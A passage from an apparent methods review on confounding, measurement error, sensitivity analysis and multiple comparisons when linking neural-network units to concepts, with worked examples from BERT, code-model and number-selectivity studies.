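Controlling for a variable can strengthen an association just by removing noise. Suppose a unit's activation correlates with toxicity at 0.50 and with comment length at 0.70, and length is unrelated to toxicity. With length held fixed, the partial correlation with toxicity is 0.50 / √0.51 = 0.70. The correlation rises because the control removes the variation in activation associated with length. The slope relating activation to toxicity is unchanged, so the unit does not respond more strongly to toxicity.

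The correlations before and after control must also use the same measure. For prompts about sequences such as days of the week, Billa found a correlation of 0.81 between a layer's score and the effect of steering at that layer. The correlation was 0.87 after controlling for the layer's depth. The first is a rank correlation and the second is an ordinary partial correlation, so the change of measure may explain the increase.

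A reversed sign can also mean that the label measures something different once the control is fixed. In *Revisiting Non-Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models*, Nishida, Shikoda and colleagues (2026) tested whether ten language models answer questions more accurately about people and things that their training text mentions more often. They counted all mentions of each person or thing and, separately, mentions under the name used in the question. Both counts correlated positively with accuracy. The researchers then held the total number of mentions fixed for questions that used the Wikipedia article title as the name. The count for that name was no longer significantly related to accuracy in eight models and was negatively related in the other two (−0.069 and −0.084).

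Reading a name more often probably didn't make these two models less accurate. The total includes mentions under the title, so when the total is held fixed, more mentions under the title leave fewer under other names. The negative correlations may therefore mean that seeing a variety of names helps. These results concern the accuracy of whole models, but a unit's correlation could reverse in the same way if researchers counted one kind of insult and held the total number of insults fixed.

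### Leftover confounding

The 0.14 in the worked example would be evidence of a response to toxicity if the topic labels were perfect. Suppose instead that their reliability is 0.84, meaning that 84% of their variance reflects the true topic and the rest is random error. The labels then correlate with the true topic at √0.84 = 0.917. Dividing the observed correlations by this number gives the correlations with the true topic:

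activation and true topic = 0.70 / 0.917 = 0.764

toxicity and true topic = 0.60 / 0.917 = 0.655

A unit that follows only the true topic would therefore correlate with toxicity at 0.764 × 0.655 = 0.50 (equivalently, 0.70 × 0.60 / 0.84). This equals the observed correlation, so leftover confounding could explain the entire association of 0.14 that remains after control.

Careful labelling can still have a reliability of 0.84. If half of the comments are political and errors are equally common in both directions, this reliability corresponds to about 4% wrong labels. Two annotators who each made that many errors independently would agree on 92% of the comments.

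The next table shows the partial correlation between activation and toxicity after correcting for different reliabilities of the topic label.

| Assumed reliability | Corrected partial correlation |
|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0.14 |
| 0.95 | 0.11 |
| 0.90 | 0.06 |
| 0.84 | 0.00 |
| 0.80 | −0.05 |

Random errors in the toxicity label can't produce a remaining association for a unit that tracks topic, but they can make a unit that tracks toxicity look like one that tracks topic. If the toxicity label had a reliability of only 0.43 and the topic label were perfect, a unit that tracked only true toxicity would also produce all three observed correlations. But true toxicity and topic would have to correlate at 0.92, so nearly all toxic comments would be political. The topic explanation requires a correlation of only 0.65, so it is more plausible.

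Westfall and Yarkoni (2016), in *Statistically Controlling for Confounding Constructs Is Harder than You Think*, simulated how often this problem leads to false conclusions. In their opening example, ice cream sales and swimming pool deaths both rise on hot days but are otherwise unrelated. Over 120 simulated days, the two correlated at 0.49. Adjusting for people's ratings of the heat, which had a reliability of 0.40, reduced the correlation only to 0.33, while adjusting for the recorded temperature reduced it to −0.02. They repeated the simulation 10,000 times and, in 92% of runs, found a spurious partial correlation after adjusting for the ratings.

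They also calculated false-positive rates for situations typical of different sciences. In each case, the confounder fully explained the association, so a test at the usual threshold should have found a remaining association only 5% of the time. The stated reliability applies to both the confounder and the predictor of interest.

| Observations | Confounder's correlation with predictor and outcome | Reliability 0.8 | Reliability 0.4 |
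|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.6 | 7% | 12% |
| 120 | 0.5 | 9% | 20% |
| 300 | 0.4 | 9% | 19% |
| 3,000 | 0.3 | 16% | 48% |
| 30,000 | 0.2 | 25% | 76% |

The error rate is highest in the largest samples, although confounding is weakest there. More observations make the estimate more precise, but it converges on the wrong value. This matters for neural networks because researchers can easily record activations for tens of thousands of texts. Reporting an interval with the estimate does not solve the problem. In one simulation with strong confounding and reliabilities of 0.4, the true partial correlation was 0.01, but 95% of the estimates lay between 0.02 and 0.40.

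The error rate is also high for claims that two properties make separate contributions. Westfall and Yarkoni considered two noisy measures of the same property, each with a reliability of 0.8. The property had a correlation of 0.5 with the outcome. With 300 observations, both measures appeared to contribute independently more than 65% of the time. If a unit seems to respond to both "toxicity" and "hostility", the two labels may be noisy measures of one property.

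Westfall and Yarkoni recommend structural equation models, which treat the true confounder as a hidden variable and can estimate measurement error from several measurements of it. If the confounder is topic, these could be labels from several annotators. With only one set of labels, researchers can repeat the analysis for a range of assumed reliabilities, as in the table for the worked example. Westfall and Yarkoni did this for two questionnaires that measure agreeableness, a personality trait. Both scores predicted drug use independently only if their reliabilities were at least 0.92, but the reliabilities estimated from the individual questions were 0.73 and 0.79.

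This correction requires more data. With strong confounding, detecting a true partial correlation of 0.1 with 80% probability takes about 800 observations if the confounder's label is perfect, 1,600 if its reliability is 0.8, and probably tens of thousands if it is 0.4.

Measuring agreement between annotators also detects only some kinds of error. Two annotators could agree perfectly on which comments are political, and the label would still be too coarse to rule out that a unit responds mainly to immigration.

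### Size and significance

With 10,000 independent inputs, the standard error of a partial correlation is about 0.01. The remaining 0.14 would then be about fourteen standard errors from zero, but it would explain only 0.14² = 2% of the residual variance in activation. Statistical significance rules out chance as an explanation for the remainder, but it does not rule out confounding or show that the remainder is large. A more useful comparison is with the pure toxicity unit, whose partial correlation would be 0.42.

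Activations from the same text are usually not independent. If the 10,000 values came from 25 tokens in each of 400 comments, they might carry little more information than 400 independent observations, and a correlation of 0.14 would be fewer than three standard errors from zero. In the study by Nishida and colleagues, the smallest overall partial correlation was 0.042, based on 4,284 combinations of a fact and a name. It was significant at p < 0.01 but explained less than 0.2% of the residual variance. The combinations came from 2,112 facts, and if each fact counted as one observation, the correlation would be about 1.9 standard errors from zero and would not be significant at that level.

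A small sample creates the opposite risk of mistaking a real association for zero. For prompts about geography, Billa found a partial correlation of 0.37 between a layer's score and the effect of steering at that layer, with depth held fixed. This was not significant (p = 0.067). The model has only 26 layers, so a rough 95% interval runs from −0.03 to 0.67, which is compatible with both no association and a strong one. A poorly fitting adjustment can also hide an association, as the linear adjustment probably did in the study by Tieman and Markou.

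### Wording the claim

Researchers should report the association before and after adjustment, name the label they held fixed, and limit the claim to the inputs they tested. *Misstatements, misperceptions, and mistakes in controlling for covariates in observational research* warns that authors may write that they "controlled for" a variable when they did not. "We adjusted for three topic clusters" is therefore better than "we controlled for topic", because readers can judge what the adjustment left out.

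Klein regards passing such tests as necessary evidence, but not proof, that a direction measures a concept. The following wordings meet that standard for a possible toxicity unit.

| Association after control | Claim that the result permits |
|---|---|
| Unchanged, with a reliable label that correlates with both toxicity and activation | "Topic, as labelled here, does not account for the unit's association with toxicity." |
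| Smaller, above zero | "The correlation with toxicity falls from 0.50 to 0.14 at fixed topic. Errors in about 4% of the topic labels could explain the remainder." |
| Near zero, with a narrow interval | "In these comments, we found no appreciable linear association with toxicity beyond what topic explains." |
| Near zero, with a wide interval | "These data do not show whether the unit is associated with toxicity at fixed topic." |
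| Larger | "The association with toxicity is stronger at fixed topic", followed by whether the slope also rose |
| Opposite sign | "Among comments with the same topic label, the unit is less active on toxic ones", followed by whether a crossed design gives the same result |

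## Sensitivity to unmeasured confounders and to the researcher's choices

The unit in the worked example still correlates with toxicity at 0.14 when topic is held fixed. An unlabelled property, such as sarcasm, could explain this correlation. The result may also depend on which texts the researchers used, what they treated as ordinary activation and which score they calculated. Sensitivity checks measure how easily any of these could change the conclusion.

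### How strong an unmeasured confounder would have to be

Researchers can't adjust for a confounder they have not labelled, but they can calculate how strong it would have to be to reduce the association between a concept and an activation to zero. Cinelli and Hazlett (2020), in *Making sense of sensitivity*, summarise this strength as a robustness value, which is the share of variance that the confounder would have to explain in both the concept and the activation. For the concept, this is a share of the variance that the measured confounders leave unexplained, and for the activation, it is a share of the variance that the measured confounders and the concept together leave unexplained.

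The calculation starts from the correlation r, or from the partial correlation if there are measured confounders:

f = |r| / √(1 − r²)

Suppose a confounder explains a share a of the activation and a share c of the concept, and inflates their association. It accounts for the whole association when

√a × √(c / (1 − c)) = f

Setting both shares equal to the robustness value RV gives RV² = f² × (1 − RV), which has the solution

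RV = ½ × (√(f⁴ + 4f²) − f²)

For the raw correlation of 0.50, f² is 0.25 / 0.75 = 0.333 and the robustness value is ½ × (√1.444 − 0.333) = 0.43. For the partial correlation of 0.14, f² is 0.02 and the robustness value is ½ × (√0.0804 − 0.02) = 0.13.

| | Raw correlation (0.50) | Topic held fixed (0.14) |
|---|---|---|
| Robustness value | 43% | 13% |
| Confounding that would make the result non-significant, with 400 comments | 38% | 4% |
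| Share of toxicity a confounder must explain if it explains all remaining activation | 25% | 2% |

Topic illustrates the first column. It explains 36% of the variance in toxicity and 33% of the activation variance that toxicity leaves unexplained. Both shares are below 43%, so topic can't account for the entire raw correlation. Adjusting for topic still reduces the slope by three-quarters, from 0.50 to 0.125.

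A confounder could reach 13% much more easily. If only one of its two shares is above that level, the robustness value doesn't show whether the confounder could remove the association, and researchers need the equation above. For example, if the topic label has a reliability of 0.84, the true topic explains a further 11% of the variance in toxicity and 17% in activation. With these shares, the equation gives about 0.14, which equals f, so the true topic is just strong enough to remove the association.

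Collecting more comments would not raise the robustness value, because it depends on the size of the correlation. The calculation also covers several confounders acting together, including nonlinear ones, but in those cases it may overstate how much they could change the result.

### Comparison with measured confounders

Whether 13% is reassuring depends on how strong the missing confounders could be, and the measured ones give some idea of that. In the worked example, topic accounts for 0.42 of the correlation between activation and toxicity, leaving 0.08 unexplained. A second confounder unrelated to topic adds the product of its own correlations with toxicity and activation, so it would explain the remaining 0.08 if both were about 0.28. Topic's correlations with toxicity and activation are 0.60 and 0.70, so a confounder less than half as strongly correlated with each would be enough. Sarcasm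 or the use of capital letters might well reach that level.

Cinelli and Hazlett use a survey from Darfur, in western Sudan, as an example. People injured in attacks on their villages had more favourable attitudes towards peace, and the robustness value of this association was 13.9%, almost the same as for the unit. The attackers knew little about whom they were targeting within a village, but they singled out women for sexual violence, so gender was arguably the strongest influence on who was harmed. A confounder as strong as gender would explain 1% of the remaining variance in injury and at most 12% in attitudes, leaving 77% of the estimated effect. One three times as strong would still leave 32%, although the effect might no longer be statistically significant.

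The two robustness values are similar, but the Darfur result is more convincing because a confounder much stronger than gender is hard to imagine. For this reason, Cinelli and Hazlett reject any universal threshold for robustness values. They also warn that a weak benchmark can make a result look robust. If researchers had measured only comment length, and length hardly correlated with toxicity, a confounder "three times as strong as length" would still be weak.

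A regression can also give a misleading picture of a measured confounder's strength. Cinelli and Hazlett simulated an outcome with two independent, equally strong confounders and no treatment effect. Adjusting for one confounder left a false effect of 0.50. The usual informal comparison suggested that adjusting for another equally strong confounder would reduce this to 0.31, but it would actually reduce it to zero. The comparison fails because both confounders affect the treatment, so holding the treatment fixed distorts the measured confounder's apparent strength. Cinelli and Hazlett derive bounds that correct for this distortion.

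Their bounds apply only to the part of the missing confounder that is unrelated to the measured ones. This restriction matters for text, where a missing property such as immigration may be correlated with a measured one such as politics. *Assessing Omitted Variable Bias* (2022) reports that earlier robustness methods can lead to wrong conclusions when measured and missing confounders are correlated. *Relative Bias Under Imperfect Identification in Observational Causal Inference* (2025) adds that a comparison with measured variables can describe how strong a confounder would be but can't rule one out.

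Estimates are more sensitive to unmeasured confounders when the concept is closely related to a measured one. *The Role of Measured Covariates in Assessing Sensitivity to Unmeasured Confounding* (2026) documents that estimates of smoking's effect on lung cancer became more sensitive to other confounders as smoking became more closely tied to social and economic status. In the worked example, suppose an unmeasured confounder unrelated to topic adds 0.05 to the correlation between activation and toxicity. This raises the slope for toxicity by 0.05 / 0.64 = 0.08. If toxicity and topic correlated at 0.90 instead of 0.60, the slope would rise by 0.05 / 0.19 = 0.26.

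### What such a bound can exclude for a network unit

No published study appears to apply such a bound to a network unit. Researchers could easily do so, because f equals the concept's t-value (its coefficient divided by its standard error) divided by the square root of the regression's degrees of freedom. Formal sensitivity analysis is also uncommon in other fields. Cinelli and Hazlett examined 64 political science papers from 2017 that drew causal conclusions without a randomised experiment and found that only four used it.

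*Exploring Sparse Autoencoders in Text-Based Causal Confounding Adjustment* (2026) uses sparse autoencoder features to adjust for confounders in text, but does not test whether a feature's own association is confounded. In simulations with known confounders, the selected features were relevant to the confounder. When the confounder was religion, for example, one feature responded to explicit Bible references. Researchers could use similar features to find candidate confounders for a unit, then compare the strength of each candidate with the robustness value.

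The last row of the table above always applies to networks. The text determines a unit's activation, so the property of the text that the unit computes explains all of that activation. In the worked example, this property shares 2% of its remaining variance with toxicity, which is the square of the partial correlation of 0.14. A bound therefore can't exclude every other description of the unit, but it can exclude specific ones, such as a property that explains less than 13% of the remaining variance in both toxicity and activation.

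### BERT neurons on different datasets

Testing a unit on other texts can expose a confounder that nobody thought to label, because the properties that accompany a concept differ from one collection to another. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, gave an early demonstration. They represented each sentence by the 768 final-layer values that BERT computes at a special token at the start of the input. They then looked for a common pattern in the ten sentences that activated a neuron most. For neuron 221, the pattern depended on the dataset:

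| Dataset | Number of sentences | Typical top sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Questions from the website Quora | 164,246 | Questions about the meaning of a song |
| Wikipedia passages for question answering | 58,645 | Events, in sentences that begin with a date |
| Novels | 198,085 | A character takes an object from a pocket or briefcase |

A researcher with only the Quora questions might have reported a neuron for song meanings. To find out how common the problem was, Bolukbasi and colleagues added a fourth dataset of general Wikipedia text and examined 25 randomly chosen neurons. Two annotators read sets of ten sentences without knowing whether each set came from the top of a ranking or was a random sample. Both found a pattern in 80% of the sets for neurons, compared with 14% of the random samples. Across the four datasets, each neuron had 2.5 distinct patterns on average.

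The annotators found patterns among the top sentences for random directions in 82% of cases, just as often as for neurons. A clear pattern among a neuron's top sentences is therefore not evidence that the neuron has any special role.

Bolukbasi and colleagues give three reasons for these patterns. The datasets occupy different regions of BERT's activation space, so different kinds of sentence rank highest along a direction in each. Within a dataset, similar sentences lie close together, so the sentences at the extreme of almost any direction tend to resemble each other. Annotators also differed in how readily they saw patterns, reporting between 0.56 and 1.6 per direction.

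Comparing only the top ten sentences probably exaggerates how much a neuron's response depends on the dataset, because a dataset's top sentences may not activate the neuron strongly by the standards of other datasets. In 62% of the comparisons between two datasets, every sentence in one top-ten list activated the neuron more than any sentence in the other. If neuron 221 were much more active on the song questions than on the other top sentences, the song interpretation might be partly right. Ranking the sentences from all four datasets together would help to test this.

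Bolukbasi and colleagues also ran a test that used all the sentences. They took 915 words and symbols that were common in every dataset, divided the sentences into fifths by a neuron's activation, and checked whether each word became steadily more or less frequent from one fifth to the next. By chance, 1.7% of neuron-word pairs would show such a trend. In a single dataset, 23% to 30% of pairs did, but only 1.9% showed a steady trend in all four datasets.

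That is still more than chance would produce, since about 0.5% of pairs would have a trend in all four datasets if the trends were unrelated. Most of the pairs with a trend in all four also had the same direction of trend in each. The words with such trends in the most neurons were very common ones, such as "can", "is" and "are", along with the quotation mark. Some relations between neurons and words therefore hold across datasets, but most of those visible in one dataset do not.

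*Investigating the Encoding of Words in BERT's Neurons using Feature Textualization* (2023) summarises the study as showing that the concepts found in datasets do not reflect what individual neurons encode. The word counts support a weaker conclusion, since some trends held across all four datasets. Later results for other networks also show that associations can carry over to new data. For example, the age-adjusted correlations that Nerrise and colleagues found in brain scans agreed closely between two groups of patients. But those groups provided the same kind of data, whereas song questions and novels have little in common.

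### Neurons for Python constructs

Wilam measured how much neurons' responses depend on the choice of inputs. The study, a preprint by a single author, examines OpenCoder-1.5B, a language model for code with 147,456 neurons in its MLP blocks. Its concepts are 188 elements of the programming language Python, such as the "for" loop. Wilam uses three sets of generated prompts:

1. Set A contains the element in its usual role, as in "for x in range(n):".
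2. Set B contains the same word in a different role, such as in a comment, a text string or the name of a variable.
3. Set C contains ordinary code, which shows how much each neuron's activation normally varies.

Wilam draws names, lengths, nesting and surrounding code at the rates found in 253,398 real Python files. Each activation is taken at the word itself and rescaled with the neuron's mean and standard deviation in set C. The neuron's result is its average over set A minus its average over set B. A result of 2 means that the neuron's average activation is two set C standard deviations higher on the loop than on the word "for" in other roles. The results for all neurons form the element's profile.

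To measure noise, Wilam generates the prompts for sets A and B twice and compares the two profiles. Their cosine similarity is 1 if they have the same shape and 0 if they are unrelated, and the noise unit is the distance

d = √(2 × (1 − cosine similarity))

Nine checks test the method:

| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| Agreement between the two draws | Median cosine similarity of 0.986 |
| Number of prompts needed | A median of 56 out of 720 prompts gave nearly the full profile |
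| Prompt length | Affected a median of 2.4% of neurons, but 49% for "for" and 55% for "with" |
| Different mixture of surroundings | Moved the profile by a median of 2.34 noise units |
| Width of confidence intervals | About right at the median, too narrow for 33 elements |
| Matching of nearby code in sets A and B | Exceeded the permitted difference for all eight elements tested |
| Shuffled labels for sets A and B | Passed for all 31 elements tested |
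| Comparison of two halves of one set | Passed for all 31 elements tested |
| Lower limit on a neuron's standard deviation | Moved the profile by at most 0.035 noise units |

Only the two null tests, which used shuffled labels and split halves, had a pass mark that could have stopped the analysis. Each shows how large a profile can get when there is no real difference to find. The actual profiles were typically 10.7 times the 95th percentile for shuffled labels and 12.8 times that for split halves, so chance is very unlikely to explain them.

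Confounding remains possible, because a neuron that responds to a correlate of the concept would pass both null tests. Wilam tried to give sets A and B the same mixture of nearby constructs, with no construct's share differing by more than 0.15, but the largest differences were between 0.19 and 0.68. For example, a neuron that responds to comparisons can look like a neuron for "if" when comparisons accompany "if" statements more often than they appear in set B's prompts.

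Re-weighting set B could correct the mismatch for two of the eight elements, "for" and "with". It moved the profile of "for" by 2.95 noise units and that of "with" by 5.50, and it changed which neurons responded most to "with". Wilam still kept the original profiles, because re-weighting used only a fifth to a third of the prompts and made the results noisier. Claims about these eight elements are therefore partly about the code that tends to accompany them.

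### Changes in the mixture and the baseline

The shift of 2.34 noise units comes from changing the proportions of names, surroundings and other recorded properties. Only 4 of the 188 profiles stayed within one noise unit, so the variation seen when drawing new prompts from the same mixture greatly understates how much the results depend on the inputs.

The noise unit is small, however, because both draws use the same eight basic versions of each element and differ only in details such as names. After the change of mixture, the median cosine similarity to the original profile was 0.91, so most profiles kept much of their shape, unlike the interpretations of neuron 221 in BERT. But Wilam tested only one designed alternative mixture, and a very different collection of code could have a larger effect.

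The selection of neurons also depends on the baseline. Wilam calculates each neuron's mean and standard deviation separately for 20 kinds of position, defined by the type of token and how far into the prompt it occurs. With fewer, broader kinds, the new selections of the 5% of neurons with the largest responses shared a median of 73% to 87% of their neurons with the original selections. For 78 to 167 of the 169 elements compared, depending on the baseline, this overlap was smaller than the overlap between the selections from the two draws of prompts.

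The choice of baseline can reverse a conclusion. During training, the response to 144 of 169 elements rose when Wilam measured it in standard deviations, but the response to 148 fell in raw units. The neurons' ordinary variation had shrunk, so a smaller response could amount to more standard deviations. Wilam therefore uses raw units to measure the size of a response.

The selected neurons correspond only partly to either words or grammatical roles. In Python, "for" appears both in loops and in comprehensions, a compact way to build lists. The neurons selected for these two uses overlapped by 25% to 27%, compared with 5% by chance and 87% between the two draws for the loop. OpenCoder also uses different tokens for "for" at the start of a line and after an indent. Loops with these two tokens shared only 49% of their neurons, although "for" has the same role in both. Calling them "loop neurons"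 would therefore hide the fact that the selection also depends on whether "for" is indented.

Ablation provides separate evidence that the network uses these neurons. For 16 elements, Python's grammar fixes the token at certain positions, so it is easy to measure whether the model still predicts that token. Zeroing the selected neurons raised the model's prediction error at these positions by a median of 0.40 nats more than zeroing random sets of the same size. That difference multiplies the typical probability of the correct token by about 0.67. The increase in error was larger than the random-set average for 14 of the 16 elements, and for eight it was larger than for any of 320 random sets.

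The ablation does not show which baseline identifies the right neurons. Neurons selected using a single mean and standard deviation for all positions had an even larger effect, 0.73 nats. Wilam attributes this to neurons that are highly active at particular positions, regardless of the element. Ablating them can disrupt the model even if they do not track the element. The study covers only one model and one programming language, and nobody has yet repeated it on a second model.

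### The choice of score

Two researchers with the same activations and labels can disagree about a unit because they use different scores. In the tests by Oikarinen and colleagues described earlier, a useful score should fall when half of the correct labels are removed, and also when wrong labels are added.

Suppose that 100 of 10,000 comments are toxic, and that a unit's activation is 1 on the toxic comments and 0 on all others. Its correlation with the toxicity label is 1. Deleting half of the toxicity labels lowers the correlation to 0.71, but the difference in mean activation between comments with and without the label only falls from 1 to 0.995, because the 50 comments that lost their label are averaged with 9,900 civil ones. If 100 civil comments are wrongly labelled toxic instead, the correlation falls to 0.70. But all of the comments that activate the unit are still labelled toxic,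 so a researcher who looks only at those comments would miss the labelling errors.

Oikarinen and colleagues found the same weaknesses in real units from vision and language models. The table shows the percentage of units for which each score fell noticeably.

| Score | Half of correct labels deleted | Wrong labels added |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation | 99% | 100% |
| Cosine similarity | 99% | 99% |
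| Area under the precision–recall curve | 96% | 99% |
| F1 score | 94% | 100% |
| Intersection over union | 94% | 100% |
| AUC, activation predicts label | 53% | 100% |
| AUC, label predicts activation | 95% | 59% |
| Difference in mean activation | 60% | 99% |
| Share of strongly activating inputs that have the concept | 99% | 0% |
| Share of inputs with the concept that strongly activate the unit | 46% | 100% |
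| Rank correlation | 64% | 49% |
| Accuracy | 24% | 70% |

The first five scores also passed the same tests on simulated units. Intersection over union is the number of inputs that have the concept and activate the unit, divided by the number that do either. The F1 score and the precision–recall curve also combine precision and recall, which appear separately further down the table, so they are affected both when the unit activates without the concept and when it fails to activate on an input that has the concept.

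AUC's weakness depends on which variable is used to predict the other. Suau and colleagues used activation to predict the toxicity label. In that direction, AUC reliably changes when labels are added but often does not when they are deleted. The 59% figure for added labels applies to the reverse calculation, which uses the label to predict whether the unit is active.

These weaknesses can lead to the wrong description of a unit. Suppose a unit responds only to slurs. A score that ignores added labels may rate "toxicity" as highly as "slurs", because every comment with a slur is also toxic. A score that ignores deleted labels may rate "slurs against immigrants" as highly as "slurs". Oikarinen and colleagues got essentially the same results when they replaced the randomly enlarged concepts with real broader categories.

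The choice of inputs can make a good metric unreliable. To save labelling costs, some researchers take half of their inputs from those that activate a unit most and the other half at random. With this sampling, adding wrong labels lowered the correlation for only 60% of units, compared with nearly all units when Oikarinen and colleagues used the full data. Strongly activating inputs dominate such a sample, so the correlation mostly measures how many of those inputs have the concept.

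Oikarinen and colleagues also compared the metrics on units whose concepts they knew, such as the output neurons of image classifiers. They scored many pairs of units and concepts and checked whether the correct pairs ranked highest. On a scale from about 0 for guessing to 1 for a perfect ranking, correlation scored 0.88, cosine similarity 0.87, the area under the precision–recall curve 0.84, AUC with activation as the predictor 0.76, and the difference in means 0.70. Cosine similarity also has the drawback of being very sensitive to a unit's average activation.

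Rank correlation scored only 0.09. Most inputs in these tests neither had the concept nor activated the unit, so the order of irrelevant inputs largely determined the result. Rank correlation is therefore a poor choice for rare concepts. Hidden units may also be harder to score than output neurons, because training does not assign each of them a single concept.

A score can also be uninformative because it is close to its maximum. Wilam trained probes to distinguish sets A and B, using activations from checkpoints saved during OpenCoder's training. Their median accuracy was already 99.8% at the first checkpoint and stayed near that level until the end, even though the raw response to "for" fell by almost half over the same period.

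Researchers who try several datasets, baselines and scores should report all the results. Reporting only the best result hides how much the association depends on these choices and makes a chance finding more likely.

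## Chance associations when thousands of units are searched

Wilam's study of Python constructs covered 147,456 neurons. If none of them was related to a concept, testing each one at the 1% level would still produce about 1,475 significant associations. The strength of the evidence for a toxicity unit therefore depends on how many units the researchers searched to find it.

The search also inflates the best unit's score. With 400 comments, the correlation between an unrelated unit and the toxicity label varies around zero with a standard error of 0.05. The largest of 147,456 such correlations would be about 0.23 if the units were independent, and probably somewhat smaller if they were correlated. The raw correlation of 0.50 in the worked example is far above that, but the partial correlation of 0.14 is below it. About 750 unrelated units would reach 0.14 by chance, so a partial correlation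 of that size would be weak evidence if the researchers had found the unit by ranking all neurons by partial correlation.

The same inflation affects real associations. Suppose 1,000 independent units each have a true correlation of 0.20 with toxicity. In a sample of 400 comments, the highest observed correlation would be about 0.35, but that unit would average 0.20 on new comments. A lower correlation on new inputs is therefore normal and does not prove that the original association was false.

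### Held-out inputs and stricter thresholds

The simplest remedy is to choose a unit using one half of the inputs and measure its association on the other half. Because the second half was not used to choose the unit, it gives an unbiased estimate, and a single test on it needs no correction for multiple comparisons. If researchers retested all 1,475 chance hits at the 1% level, about 15 would pass again, roughly half of them with the opposite sign. All tokens from the same text must be in the same half, or a coincidence in one comment could count twice.

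Researchers can also use all their inputs for the search and require stronger evidence. The Bonferroni correction divides the significance level by the number of tests, which here gives 0.05 / 147,456 = 0.00000034. With 400 comments, a unit then needs a correlation of about 0.25 to be significant. The correction limits the family-wise error rate, the probability of even one false positive, to 5%.

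That standard is severe for researchers who expect many real hits and can tolerate a few false ones. They can control the false discovery rate instead, which is the expected share of false positives among the reported units. If 3,000 neurons pass at the 1% level and chance could account for nearly 1,475 of them, up to about half of the list is probably false. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure sorts the p-values and finds the largest k for which

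kth smallest p-value ≤ k × q / m

where m is the number of tests and q is the acceptable share of false positives. It then reports the k units with the smallest p-values. To report 3,000 of the 147,456 neurons at q = 10%, the largest of their p-values could be at most 0.002. The standard guarantee requires valid p-values and tests that are independent or positively dependent.

### Shuffled labels

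Network units are correlated with each other, and their activations rarely follow a textbook distribution. Shuffling the labels avoids assumptions about either:

1. Reassign the labels to the inputs at random, leaving the activations unchanged.
2. Repeat the whole search and record the best unit's score.
3. Do this 1,000 times and compare the real best score with the 1,000 shuffled ones.

A real score that exceeds at least 950 of the shuffled scores is significant at about the 5% level, with the search already taken into account.

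*Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?* (2021) evaluates probes for geographical knowledge by comparing their error with the average error over ten shuffles of the targets. For numerical targets, it reports 1 minus the ratio of the real error to this average, so 0 means no better than shuffled targets and 1 means no error. Ten shuffles can give a usable baseline but not strong evidence against chance, because even a result that beats all ten has a p-value of 1/11, or about 0.09.

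Shuffling can also control for a measured confounder. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes to predict whether patching in an internal state from a model's written-out reasoning will succeed. States from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could score well by detecting position. The paper therefore shuffles the labels only among states at the same position. All 50 probes did better with the real labels than with shuffled ones, by an average AUC of 0.284 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B.

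In the worked example, researchers could shuffle toxicity labels separately within political and non-political comments. The shuffled labels would still correlate with topic at 0.60, and the unit would correlate with them at 0.42 on average. The unit's correlation with the real labels, 0.50, is about 2.8 standard deviations above that average.

### Control tasks

A probe on a whole layer has many adjustable weights and can learn to recognise individual words. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, introduced control tasks to measure this ability. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) describes how to build one for part of speech. Each distinct word receives a random part of speech, and every occurrence of the word then carries that label. "Walk" might be an adverb throughout the control data. Unlike shuffled labels,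 these labels are learnable, but only by memorising words. Selectivity is the difference between the two accuracies:

selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

Hewitt and Liang found that simple linear and bilinear probes were more selective for part of speech than multilayer probes of similar accuracy. Dropout is the most popular way to constrain a multilayer probe, but it often did not make the probe more selective.

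*Probing via Prompting* (2022) challenges the assumption, used to interpret control tasks, that only the probe can learn random labels. Its probe reached 74.48% on a control task, only 19.80 points below its accuracy on real parts of speech. That would make it the least selective probe in the comparison, but other experiments in the paper suggested otherwise. If the probe alone were responsible for the control accuracy, it should learn the random labels from any representation. But a representation that makes words easy to identify also makes their random labels easy to predict, so low selectivity can partly reflect the representation.

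High selectivity is ambiguous too. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, treats it as a sign that the representation encodes the property itself, but a probe that relied on cues such as a preceding "to" would also do well on real parts of speech and poorly on the control task.

A single unit has too few adjustable parameters to memorise a vocabulary, but control tasks are still useful when researchers search many units. Suppose 10,000 tokens come from 500 equally common words, and each unit's activation depends only on the word. If researchers shuffle the token labels individually, they get a standard error of 0.01 for each correlation. If they instead assign one random label per word, they get about 0.045, which is more realistic because there are effectively only 500 observations. The best of 147,456 unrelated units would then reach a correlation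 of about 0.2, compared with less than 0.05 under individual shuffling.

### The dispute over number-selective units

In 2019, Nasr, Viswanathan and Nieder, in *Number detectors spontaneously emerge in a deep neural network*, reported units that respond to the number of items in an image. Their network had learned only to recognise objects. They showed it dot patterns with 16 different numbers of dots, from 1 to 30, in three sets of images:

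- The standard set used circular dots of random size and spacing.
- One control set kept total dot area and dot density the same for all numbers.
- Another control set used different shapes and kept the area of the outline around the whole group the same.

Each combination of number and set had seven images, for a total of 336. A unit counted as number-selective if an analysis of variance found a significant effect of number (p < 0.01) but no significant effect of image set and no interaction between the two. Of the 37,632 units in the final convolutional layer, 3,601 (9.6%) passed. Each responded most to a preferred number, much like neurons recorded in monkeys.

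Zhang and Wu (2020), in *On Numerosity of Deep Neural Networks*, argued that 336 images were far too few for so many units. They repeated the analysis with more images, and also with an untrained network whose weights were random.

| Network | Images per number and set | Number-selective units |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on objects (original result) | 7 | 9.6% |
| Trained on objects | 20 | about 2% |
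| Trained on objects | 80 | 0% |
| Untrained | 7 | 12.8% |
| Trained to classify numbers | 100 | about 60% |

Zhang and Wu concluded that the original finding was a product of the small sample, but chance alone explains it poorly. A valid test at the 1% level produces about 1% false positives whatever the sample size, so it would select about 376 units by chance, not 3,601. Activations can violate the test's assumptions, which may have raised the false-positive rate, but the rate would have to be nearly 10% to account for all 3,601 units.

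The selection rule could also explain the decline. A unit had to show no significant effect of image set, and tests on larger samples detect smaller effects. For example, a unit might respond strongly to number but have a difference between image sets that amounts to only 1% of its residual variance. With 336 images, the test would detect this difference about one time in six, so the unit would usually count as number-selective. With 80 images per combination, the test would almost always detect it and exclude the unit. The decline to zero is therefore evidence against units that are completely unaffected by the dots' appearance, but not against units that respond to number. Counting the units with a significant effect of number at each sample size, regardless of other effects, would show whether units that respond to number also disappear.

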